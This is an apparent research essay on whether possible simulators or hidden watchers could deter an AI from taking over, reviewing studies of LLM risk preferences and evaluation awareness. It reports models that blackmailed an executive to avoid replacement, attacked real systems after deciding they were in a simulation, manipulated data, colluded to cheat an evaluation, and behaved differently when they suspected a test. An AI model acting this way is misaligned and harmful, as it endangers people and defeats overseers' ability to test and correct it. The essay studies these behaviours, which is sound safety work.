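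Designers can make a learner treat missing data as a sign of ignorance instead of safety. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues tested this in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), using a small driving simulation with a short route that led to a crash on about 27 percent of drives. One agent tried to avoid the worst outcomes but relied on a single estimate of the danger. As long as its data contained no crashes, it estimated the danger at zero and took the short route. Another agent considered every crash probability that was reasonably consistent with its few observations, and it never crashed. However, the researchers had already included a crash among the possible outcomes. An agent can be cautious about simulators in this way only if the possibilities it considers already include them.

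Another approach is to estimate disasters from smaller losses. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) did this for a program that protects investors against market movements. They fitted a curve to the losses above a threshold, and their program lost less in extreme scenarios than one that used only the raw observations. This works when a crash resembles a larger version of falls the program has already seen. An AI's training contains no smaller version of simulators ending the world, unless the AI counts its developers' hidden tests as one.

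Rare rewards are hard to learn from too, which matters for offers like Matolcsi's. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if an agent earns reward only when an event of probability ε happens, the average learning signal in any direction is at most √ε times the signal's typical size. That is about 3 percent for a 1 in 1,000 event and zero for an event that never happens. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) reports an experiment in which a new method learned from winning episodes inserted into training at a rate of 1 in 1,000, while two established methods needed a rate of about 1 in 100.

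### What text can add

Unlike a learner trained only by reward, a language model is trained on text about simulated universes, secret tests and gods who see everything. People who read about a small risk tend to give it too much weight, and may do so even without being told the odds. Hertwig and Wulff cite research in which imagining an event, such as committing a robbery and getting arrested, made people think it more likely. People also judge a general danger more probable when someone divides it into specific ones. If language models share this tendency, a list of possible watchers, such as distant descendants, aliens and gods, could make an AI give more weight to the idea that it is being watched.

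These human findings may not carry over to language models. A person who reads a leaflet usually takes it as information about the world, whereas a language model is first trained only to predict the next piece of text. The model could learn what people write about watchers without forming any estimate of how likely watchers are. It might also overestimate their likelihood, since stories that hint at a hidden watcher often reveal one.

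Hertwig and Wulff report that when people have both a description and their own experience, experience often influences their choices more. They cite an analysis of 14 well-known oddities in how people choose between described gambles. Most disappeared or reversed after a few choices with feedback, even though people could still read the full description. A warning has more effect if it arrives before someone has had a run of safe experiences. Written warnings have this advantage with a language model, because it is trained on most of its text before it receives any rewards.

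### When reward meets what a model has read

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) studied this directly in language models small enough that the researchers could write all the training text themselves. Each model first learned from nine million puzzle games. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will work. If locks change 5 percent of the time, an ideal player tries the key twice before switching to the hammer.

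The models at first reproduced the hesitation in their training text. After two failures, they gave the hammer a probability of 56 percent, close to the 57 percent chance that the lock had changed. Training by reward raised the hammer's probability to 77 percent. After a single failure, when the key was still the better bet, it lowered that probability from 22 to 10 percent. Reward training made the models' decisions firmer and, in most cases, better.

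The result was different when the games rarely showed anyone switching in time. When the hammer appeared in at most 1 in 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 training runs learned to use it. Reward also cut the small probability that the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept winning games. At the 1 in 232 level, 15 of 20 further runs learned to switch when given four to eight times as much training.

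A model that has read about simulators might similarly start with a slight tendency to hesitate before a drastic act, then lose some of it as bolder habits earn rewards. But the same experiment gives some reason to expect that tendency to grow instead. Runs that learned to switch usually did so for all nine obstacles tested. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during reward training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. An AI that often earns rewards by considering who might check its work could extend that habit to simulators. The comparison is loose because these models had at most 85 million parameters, the experiment involved rarely tried actions rather than rare events, and the obstacles were much more alike than a code reviewer and the operator of a simulated universe.

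Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, saw a larger model become less cautious after training with reward. They trained a four-billion-parameter medical language model to question simulated patients before choosing a treatment. In one experiment, the model first learned from examples to gather evidence carefully. Training with reward then raised its average score by making it ask fewer questions, but it did worse on dangerous cases. The evidence is thin, since the held-out cases for one of the three tasks included only two high-risk patients. The experiment also penalized questions, which gave the model a direct incentive to ask fewer.

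Whether reward would reduce an AI's interest in simulators may similarly depend on whether that interest hurts its performance. If thinking about simulators wastes time or distracts the AI from its task, training will discourage it. If it does neither, reward may leave whatever the AI learned from text largely unchanged. Even an AI that has stopped thinking about simulators during ordinary tasks might think of them again before a takeover, because a takeover would resemble none of those tasks.

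It is well established that people respond differently to odds they are told and odds they learn by sampling. Because reward training learns from the outcomes of its episodes, outcomes outside them add nothing directly. The puzzle experiment shows that reward can strengthen or weaken what small models have learned from text. It is still conjecture that large language models pick up an exaggerated concern about unseen watchers from text, or that reward then reduces it. None of these studies tested how an AI treats simulators.

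Suppose an AI acts on a weighted average of the probability it has drawn from text and the frequency it has met in training, which is zero for simulators. If text leads it to a credence of 20 percent in Matolcsi's simulators, text must have more than 45 percent of the weight for the average to pass the 1/11 that his offer requires. If text leads it to a credence of one in ten million in the test in *Alignment by default*, only 0.45 percent of the weight is enough, provided that the AI doesn't round such small probabilities down to zero.

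## Language models choosing between gambles

Researchers can offer a language model a choice between gambles and check whether its answers match an expected-utility calculation. These tests bear mainly on the third of the four steps, in which a system weighs its credence against the stakes. The researchers state the odds in the question, so the results don't depend on whether the model would have thought of the possibility itself or how likely it would have judged that possibility to be.

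### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

The best-known study is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to reply only "A" or "B". They asked each question 20 times, putting each outcome first 10 times.

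They then looked for a utility function that could have produced the answers. They assumed that each outcome has an average utility μ, and that its utility varies randomly around this average with a standard deviation of σ. The model should then choose outcome *x* over outcome *y* with probability

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ(*x*)² + σ(*y*)²) )

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages differ by 0.5 and both outcomes have a σ of 0.5, the model should pick the better one about 76 percent of the time. A program adjusts every μ and σ until these predictions match the observed answers as closely as possible.

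To check that the program had not just memorized the answers, the researchers tested it on comparisons they had left out. In a later version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0 percent of GPT-4o's choices on these, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random. The fit tended to be better for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Circular preferences like those of the fruit trader were also rarer in higher-scoring models, and occurred in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples for the largest models.

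A consistent ranking of outcomes doesn't show how a model treats uncertainty, so Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries to the list, such as a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing. They estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. If $100 has a utility of 0.8 and nothing has a utility of −0.4, the lottery should have a utility of 0.2. If the model's choices imply 0.5, the error is 0.3. These errors were generally smaller in models with higher MMLU scores, with a correlation of −0.87.

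The correlation was weaker, at −0.68, when the models had to estimate the odds themselves. For example, the utility a model assigns to a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should be the average of its utilities for each possible Democratic candidate winning, weighted by that candidate's chance of being the winner. These cases are closer to the decision an AI would face about simulators, since nobody would tell it the odds.

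These results are the best evidence that language models can weigh probabilities against stakes. But an AI that ignores any outcome less likely than one in a million would pass a test at 50 percent odds as easily as a maximizer would. Another of the researchers' tests has the same limitation, because it used chances such as 70 and 20 percent.

### Whether there is one ranking to find

Some of the models' answers depended on which outcome came first. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o always answered "A", whichever option that was. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. When they raised the sum to $10,000, GPT-4o always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it always took the car. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predicted the models'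 other choices much better. This argument is persuasive, at least for choices between outcomes that the model values about equally.

The effect of wording is harder to dismiss. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long extracts of computer code. However, a reader who reran some of the experiments with these two models found that changing the meaning of the question had a larger effect. The original question asks the model to compare two pieces of news, such as 600 people from one religion being saved from a terminal illness and 500 from another. When the reader added that the people in the other option would die, the models' preferences for some religions and nationalities over others became much weaker.

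Those preferences had produced the paper's most quoted claim, that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated such exchange rates by fitting the utility of saving *N* people to a logarithmic curve. Every tenfold increase in *N* adds the same utility on that curve, so a modest shift in utility can change the exchange rate a great deal. Mazeika replied to the reader that the new wording described different states of the world, so the utilities should differ. He also agreed that a model has no single utility function, and said that letting the models reason before they answered brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

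If the results depend on the wording, a model's response to simulators could depend on how the idea of them comes up. The model might choose differently after reading a sentence about the Earth that mentions only what the AI would gain than after reading one that also mentions the people who would die.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested a more basic requirement, that a model which prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote a series of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models then chose between every version and each of 30 unrelated outcomes. A series passed if the model always chose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same unrelated outcome.

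On average, only 59.5 percent of the series passed. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1 percent with reasoning turned on, while GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 percent with reasoning and 41.3 percent without. The models could identify the better version when they saw two side by side, choosing it about 97 percent of the time. Their choices often didn't follow the same order when they compared each version with something else.

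This test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in a series of seven counts as a failure. Most series rose overall, and a version's place in its series helped predict held-out choices. Ajayi and colleagues also left out outcomes that could be improved only in quantity, so they did not test whether models want eleven planets more than ten. Still, their results suggest that a model would not always be more likely to accept a better offer from simulators.

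Random noise might explain failures like these, and Mazeika and colleagues' method treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this idea. If a model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This rule holds for any single ranking with the same kind of noise for every outcome. All the models broke it by more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, so it could explain some of these violations, but the result makes a single ranking less plausible.

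*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when models estimated amounts of money on a person's behalf. If someone would pay $15 for one item and $10 for another, a $5 payment should make them indifferent to swapping the first for the second. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way. This matters for the deterrence argument because a maximizer has to know how much it values each outcome as well as which it prefers. An AI that gave ten planets one value as a reward and another as an alternative to the Earth could multiply probabilities by values correctly and still decide differently depending on which value it used.

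### Errors that change from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how much of a model's error is consistent. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the correct answer is 10, and a model's answers average 13 with a variance of 16. The squared bias is 9, so the total error is 9 + 16 = 25, and variance accounts for 64 percent of it. The researchers call this share the model's error-incoherence. It is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer and 1 if its answers are right on average but scattered. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities.

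The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Across these tasks, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more thought, which could explain this pattern, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

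Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves in steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They seemed to learn the goal before they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

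Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But their tasks all had known correct answers or a fixed set of options, and they did not try to measure whether the models had goals of their own. They also thought their tasks rewarded roughly what the designers wanted, and they warn that if training rewards the wrong thing, consistent error could come to dominate as models improve.

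This kind of incoherence is different from the kind that money pumps exploit. An AI that always ignores remote risks would make the same error every time and so score 0, while an AI that weighs the risks correctly on average but erratically would score 1. The second kind might be deterred on Monday and not on Tuesday. Suppose it considers every day whether to take the Earth, and decides against it 99 percent of the time. If each day's decision is independent, the chance that it still hasn't taken the Earth after a year is

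0.99³⁶⁵ ≈ 2.6%

This gives Matolcsi's simulators another reason to insist that the AI bind itself early, because the AI would then need to make the right decision only once.

An AI could also make its decisions steadier by considering a question several times and combining the answers. When the researchers averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, so averaging 32 answers cut it to about one thirty-second. They doubt this would work for actions in the world, since an AI usually can't undo an action and try again. But an AI could average its conclusions about simulators before it acts.

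### Risk at ordinary odds

Several researchers have tested whether language models depart from expected utility in the same ways as people. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave five models decisions in scenarios described in words, then the same decisions as bare mathematics. It reports that prospect theory describes the choices of both people and language models, and attributes this to the models picking up human habits of judgment from human language. The description of the scenario also influenced the models' choices.

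*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) used lotteries in which each option had two possible prizes. In one series, the first option was always a 30 percent chance of $40 and a 70 percent chance of $10, which is worth $19 on average. The second was a 10 percent chance of a large prize and a 90 percent chance of $5. The large prize rose from $68 to $1,700 over 14 questions. An agent that maximizes its average winnings should switch to the second option once the large prize passes $145, at the seventh question. An agent that switches later gives less weight to the 10 percent chance, cares less about each extra dollar, or both.

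The researchers told the models to answer without reasoning. They also replaced some percentages with verbal expressions of uncertainty, and concluded that the models' decisions were unstable when uncertainty was expressed this way. An AI that wondered about simulators would probably think of them as "possible" or "unlikely" unless it estimated a probability.

Other models don't fit the human pattern. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the preferences of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small model from Google, over gambles with three possible outcomes. Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory matched these preferences. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo showed weaker human-like biases than older models, but their willingness to take risks changed with the character researchers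 gave them to play.

A model might turn down a gamble because it dislikes risk or because it thinks the odds are worse than they are. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) distinguishes these explanations by first recording how risky a model believes a situation is, then measuring how its decisions change with that belief. It finds that some models have consistent attitudes to risk. The second and third of the four steps differ in the same way. An AI that ignored simulators might think they are impossible, or it might think they are fairly likely but give that possibility little weight, and we couldn't tell which from its behavior alone.

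### One chance in a billion

No published study appears to have tested language models with Pascal's mugging, or with any gamble that has enormous stakes and a probability near one in a billion. The 10 percent chance in the lottery series is close to the 1/11 that Matolcsi's offer requires, so existing tests provide some evidence of how models might treat that offer. But 10 percent is 100 million times one in a billion, so little can be inferred from these tests about the far smaller credences that *Alignment by default* relies on.

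Extending the known patterns to such small probabilities gives contradictory answers. Prospect theory converts each probability into a decision weight. With the setting that *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* used for comparison, the standard formula gives a 1 percent chance a weight of about 8 percent and a one-in-a-billion chance a weight of about one in 48,000. An AI that had learned to overweight small chances in this way from human writing would be much easier to deter than a maximizer. But psychologists fitted the formula to people's choices at much less extreme odds, and people may ignore the remotest chances completely.

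The shape of a model's utility function also matters. Mazeika and colleagues found that logarithmic curves often fitted the models' utilities for numbers of lives and years of healthy life. Suppose an AI expects to own a million planets, values them on such a curve, and can give up one planet for a one-in-a-billion chance that simulators will multiply its holdings by *k*. Giving up the planet lowers its utility by about 10⁻⁶, and the chance raises its expected utility by ln(*k*) / 10⁹, so the AI accepts only if ln(*k*) is greater than 1,000. The simulators would have to multiply its planets by about 10⁴³⁴, far more than they could ever provide. An AI that valued every planet equally would give up one planet for the same chance of just over a billion extra planets.

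Threats would have the opposite effect on this AI. A logarithmic curve falls without limit as the number of planets approaches zero, so the AI would give up almost anything to avoid even a remote chance of losing everything. *Alignment by default* describes a test that carries this kind of risk. Whether the simulators could deter such an AI may therefore depend on whether it saw them as offering a prize or threatening a shutdown.

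Researchers could test some of this cheaply by asking a model whether it would give up half a planet for each of three gambles: a 10 percent chance of ten planets, a one-in-a-million chance of a million, and a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion. Each gamble is worth one planet on average, so a maximizer that valued planets equally would accept all three. A model with a probability threshold or bounded utility would stop accepting at some point. Researchers could tell these two apart by reducing the amount the model has to give up. Only the model with bounded utility would accept the gamble with the smallest chance once that amount was small enough.

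Models' training data probably contains many discussions of Pascal's mugging, along with the usual advice to refuse. A model's answer to the familiar story might only repeat that advice, so researchers would also need to test the same odds in ordinary-looking decisions.

### Choosing an outcome and working for it

In almost all of these studies, the model's only action was to answer a question. Mazeika and colleagues went slightly further by asking open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Critics pointed out that no painting was in danger and that the models could surely tell. Mazeika replied that what a language model says is effectively what it does. That is true of a chatbot, but less convincing for an agent that can also run commands on a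 server, because its actions may not match what it writes.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work for the outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. These utilities predicted 94.4 percent of new choices. They then asked each model to write an essay, a grant summary, a report on a technical failure or a translation to enter in a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

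The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because their entries won 76.8 percent of the time when they were told how important it was to perform well. When a win would fund something harmful, the models did worse than with no sponsor, winning only 40.5 percent.

Matolcsi's simulators, like the sponsor, promise to deliver an outcome later in return for something the AI does now. Zhou and Ackerman's result suggests that a model could say it prefers that outcome, and consistently choose it when asked, but not act differently because of the promise. That would be a failure at the fourth step, where the conclusion has to outweigh whatever else drives the system. The harmful cases fit shard theory fairly well. The models responded to causes that developers had probably trained them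 to avoid, and to direct instructions, which had probably also mattered in training, but they did not respond to their own rankings.

However, trying harder at an essay is different from choosing a plan. An AI about to take over might write down two plans, one that spares humans and one that doesn't, and ask itself which is better. That would resemble a forced choice, the kind of choice the fitted utilities predict well. The models may also not have believed in the sponsor, though the harmful cases show that they didn't ignore the promises entirely.

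### How much carries over to stronger models

Mazeika and colleagues' main results come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. Far more capable models were available by late 2026, and if the trend with MMLU scores continued, they would be closer to expected-utility maximizers at ordinary odds. But the best models in the study already scored near 90 percent on MMLU, which leaves little room to extend the trend. Among the newer models that Ajayi and colleagues tested, larger models weren't reliably more consistent, and GPT-5.4 mini was more consistent than the full GPT-5.4.

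Reasoning may matter more than size. It raised the share of passing series by 17 to 33 percentage points for all three sizes of GPT-5.4, but lowered it by about 9 points for GLM-4.5. The gains seem to conflict with Hägele and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors. But they also found that a larger reasoning budget made most models slightly more consistent. Errors were least consistent when a model happened to reason longer than usual on a question, which may be a sign that the attempt was going badly.

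The strongest models can easily multiply one in a billion by a trillion when asked, so the third step is unlikely to fail for lack of arithmetic. No one has tested whether they would do the calculation unprompted, or whether they would let an answer about remote simulators change a plan that was otherwise going well.

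## Language models that suspect they are being tested

Without prompting, language models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that someone is probably testing it. The watchers are ordinary observers, usually the model's own developers, and the tests contain clues that they are tests. Even so, evaluation awareness is the closest thing anyone has observed to an AI restraining itself because of a possible watcher.

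### How researchers detect the suspicion

The simplest way to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested is to read its reasoning. Many models write a chain of thought while working towards an answer, and researchers can search this text for remarks about tests. Reading thousands of transcripts by hand takes too long, so researchers usually have a second language model score them.

A team at Google DeepMind did this in a 2026 study of the company's Gemini models. The scorer rated each transcript from 0 to 5 for signs that Gemini thought someone had designed the situation for a purpose, and the team counted 2 or more as clear awareness that the situation was not what it seemed. A remark that the scenario was built to test honesty counted, but a phrase like "the prompt says" didn't, because models always refer to their instructions that way. The scorer was also a Gemini model, which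 might have biased it, but the team got similar results from GPT-5.4 on a sample and checked many ratings by hand.

This method misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. Many of the other Gemini transcripts contained faint hints of suspicion too ambiguous to count. Anthropic had the same problem in a 2026 audit of model behaviour. It chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model never said it was being tested, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler kinds of awareness.

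Researchers can also look inside the network, whose activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. They record these numbers while the model reads text from tests and from ordinary use, then look for a pattern that separates the two. A small program called a probe can measure how strongly that pattern appears in a new transcript, even if the model writes nothing about tests. But the probe might be detecting something else that is common in tests, such as tidy, artificial prose.

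Researchers can find out whether such a pattern affects behaviour by strengthening or weakening it while the model works, a technique called steering. According to Google DeepMind, a system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Opus reports that Claude misbehaved less when it mentioned a test, and more after steering made it mention tests less. This is better evidence than transcripts alone that awareness of being tested affects behaviour, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. But steering can have side effects, which might directly cause some of the misbehaviour.

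Schoen and colleagues met the same problem in a September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They trained models not to act covertly, and covert actions became much rarer. But the models' reasoning often mentioned a test, and the researchers found evidence that awareness of being tested was itself reducing covert behaviour, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement would remain outside a test.

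### When Claude decided that the scenario was real

In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models in a fictional company. Each model played an email assistant and read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model later that day. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way to stop him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 86 percent of runs when it faced only replacement, and in 96 percent when its instructions also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals.

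The researchers then added a notice telling Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before going on. They ran this version 500 times. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

| Claude's conclusion | Runs | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario is real | 107 (21.4%) | 59 (55.1%) |
| This is an evaluation | 324 (64.8%) | 21 (6.5%) |
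| No conclusion | 69 (13.8%) | Not reported |

Claude was more than eight times as likely to blackmail the executive after saying that the scenario was real. However, the researchers did not control what Claude believed. Claude reached its conclusion in the same reasoning in which it decided what to do, so it might have been more likely to call the scenario real when it was already leaning towards blackmail. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. The steering results for Claude Opus make it more plausible that the belief had some effect.

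The notice itself seems to have made a large difference. Even if all 69 runs without a conclusion ended in blackmail, the total would be 149 out of 500, or about 30 percent, compared with at least 86 percent without the notice. Anthropic suggests that models may normally treat a situation as real unless something prompts them to consider otherwise. If so, deterrence without the notice failed largely at the first of the four steps, because the model hadn't considered that someone might be watching.

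The email assistant was told that it might be in an evaluation, whereas an AI about to take over the world would receive no such notice about simulators. The notice was also evidence of an evaluation, since an ordinary employer would have little reason to give it.

The researchers asked Claude to choose between two possibilities rather than estimate a probability. Claude may then have acted on its choice as if it were certain, like the crude reasoner Matolcsi means to persuade with a million simulations, or it may have kept some doubt and weighed it. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't measure how the rate of blackmail changed with Claude's credence.

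### Why the purpose of the test matters

Google DeepMind's study of Gemini complicates the idea that models behave better when they are aware of being tested. The study used three sets of tests. The first put Gemini in 40 work situations where a target conflicted with ethics, such as a clinic that needed complete patient records before an audit but was missing some of the data. In the second, Gemini had 15 guesses to find a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that were wrong 30 percent of the time. It was told not to cheat, but it could have looked up the answer on the computer it was using. The third was a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario.

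Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when it clearly realised that a situation was artificial as it did overall. Its behaviour depended more on what it thought the situation was for. It behaved better than usual when it suspected a safety test or a trap, and worse when it suspected a puzzle or a simulation without consequences. In one run of the blackmail scenario, it treated the affair, the deadline and the unreachable chief executive as parts of a puzzle whose solution was blackmail. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably avoided unethical actions in all three sets of tests.

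Sometimes Gemini suspected a safety test and misbehaved anyway. In one run it called the task an ethics test, then manipulated the data while praising the puzzle as clever. The team says its results don't prove that Gemini's interpretation caused its behaviour, but thinks it plausible that Gemini is unusually inclined to see contrived situations as puzzles. The team saw similar behaviour in Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer.

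A critic of *Alignment by default* doubted that an AI could know what its simulators wanted. Gemini sometimes mistook even ordinary tests of its ethics for puzzles. An AI that thought its whole world was a test of ability might conclude that the simulators would reward a successful takeover.

### Models that doubt their surroundings

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes several transcripts in which the model clearly recognised that it was in a synthetic environment. In one, Gemini noticed that an email it had just sent was timestamped two hours later than the current time given in its instructions. It wondered whether this was a fault in a simulation, then carried on without mentioning it.

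In another transcript, Gemini had to solve problems with a calculator that gave wrong answers. It considered correcting the tool, but reasoned that in environments like this one it should usually accept the tool's results, because a later check might depend on them. Here the suspicion affected how Gemini thought it should do the task.

Google found that during training, Gemini sometimes expressed frustration at tasks that seemed contradictory or impossible, occasionally along with the thought that its environment might be unrealistic. In one case it wrote "My trust in reality is fading", and its reasoning included a drawing of a figure flipping a table. Google looked for signs that Gemini had deliberately done badly because it recognised a test, and found none.

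*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the model frequently believes it is in an evaluation when it isn't, and assumes that all of its reality is fabricated. The post adds that Gemini can recite a string that the makers of a well-known set of tests put in their files so that developers could exclude those files from training data. This suggests that Google trained it on many tests, which might have taught it to suspect a test when there isn't one.

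These doubts extend well beyond real tests, but they don't show that Gemini takes speculative observers seriously. In the examples Google quotes, Gemini suspects a faulty task, a checking program or the scenario's writer, not someone simulating the universe. The loss of trust in reality also appeared during a task that made no sense, so it might have been an expression of frustration that affected no later decision.

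### When belief in a simulation removes restraint

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that attacked real organisations partly because they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic had asked them to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that the environment was simulated and had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations.

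Early in its run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real, and that this would not be acceptable. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the real organisations that vouched for the security of its connections. It also treated the 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment. It went ahead, and its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. When automated scanners began installing the software, Claude took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

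Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but never stopped for that reason. In two of them it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. An internal research model attacked a real system it mistook for part of the simulation, but stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic cautions that these incidents were not a controlled comparison. It saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own.

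Mythos 5's reasoning shows how the deterrence argument could backfire. Suppose that an AI gives its task a value of *g* whether or not the world is real, and that it dislikes harming people by an amount *h*, but only if they are real. It has a credence of *p* that it is in a simulation with no real victims and no one who will punish it. It will go ahead when

*g* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

which means when *p* is greater than 1 − *g*/*h*. If the harm matters ten times as much to the AI as the task, it needs a credence above 90 percent. If the harm matters only twice as much, 50 percent is enough.

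Nelson and Matolcsi designed their offers for an AI that doesn't care about humans, so the possibility of being in a simulation could only give it a reason to spare them. An AI that cares about humans already has a reason to spare them, which the same possibility can weaken. It would still hold back if it expected the simulators to punish cruelty or thought that simulated people could suffer. The people in Bostrom's simulations have experiences like ours, but a model that thinks it is in a test with scripted characters may believe that its actions harm no one.

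A model can also do harm without any such mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls its agents' actions in the July break-in misaligned with their assigned tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they wanted to help other agents and thought the attack would help them all cheat on the evaluation.

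### From real graders to imagined ones

The same incident is an unusually close parallel to the case of a watcher who may not exist. The agents believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They got this idea from a research paper about the evaluation, but METR understands that OpenAI hadn't set up any such grader. The agents already had a way to work out answers that would have passed, yet they spent days on projects to satisfy or fool this grader. At least 20 percent of the agents METR examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the record.

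So a model can change its plans a great deal because of a watcher it has only read about. But the agents had specific evidence about how their own evaluation might work, and graders of some kind had judged their work throughout training. Their belief also led them to hide what they had done instead of stopping. An AI that believed in simulators might similarly try to appear merciful.

Other evidence suggests that the habit could extend to simulators. Højmark and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with invented documents about what its grader preferred, and Gemini suspects tests even in ordinary conversations. If training teaches an AI to ask who might have arranged its situation, the AI could keep asking after ruling out its developers. An opportunity to take over the world would probably look suspicious to it, because developers are likely to stage one in a test.

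The argument against deterrence by unseen watchers is that training rewards attention to real graders and never to simulators. A model could learn to look for signs of a test, such as contrived emails and implausible deadlines, without learning anything about watchers in general. It might then show less restraint when those signs are absent, unless developers had deliberately trained it to believe in a watcher who leaves no signs.

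These two possibilities lead to opposite behaviour after a takeover. Suppose that an AI begins with a credence of 75 percent that it is in a developer's test, 20 percent that it is in base reality and 5 percent that it is in one of Matolcsi's simulations. The first figure roughly matches the ratio of three to one between Claude's two conclusions, and the others are invented. During the takeover, the AI sees none of the mistakes that 999 in 1,000 developers' tests on that scale would contain, but that base reality and a perfect simulation would both lack. Its credence in a developer's test becomes

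(0.75 × 0.001) / (0.75 × 0.001 + 0.20 + 0.05) ≈ 0.3%

Once an ideal maximizer rules out a test by its developers, only base reality and Matolcsi's simulators remain. Its credence in base reality rises to about 80 percent, and its credence in the simulators rises from 5 percent to about 20 percent, which is above the 1/11 that his offer requires. It would therefore take the simulators more seriously, whereas a model that had learned only to look for signs of a test would become less cautious.

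Current evidence fits the second model somewhat better. Claude blackmailed the executive far more often when nothing prompted it to think about tests, and models that suspect a test usually point to something in the situation that looks wrong. In these cases the possible watcher was also specific and often likely. None of the experiments tested the effect of a watcher that left no signs and that the model considered improbable.

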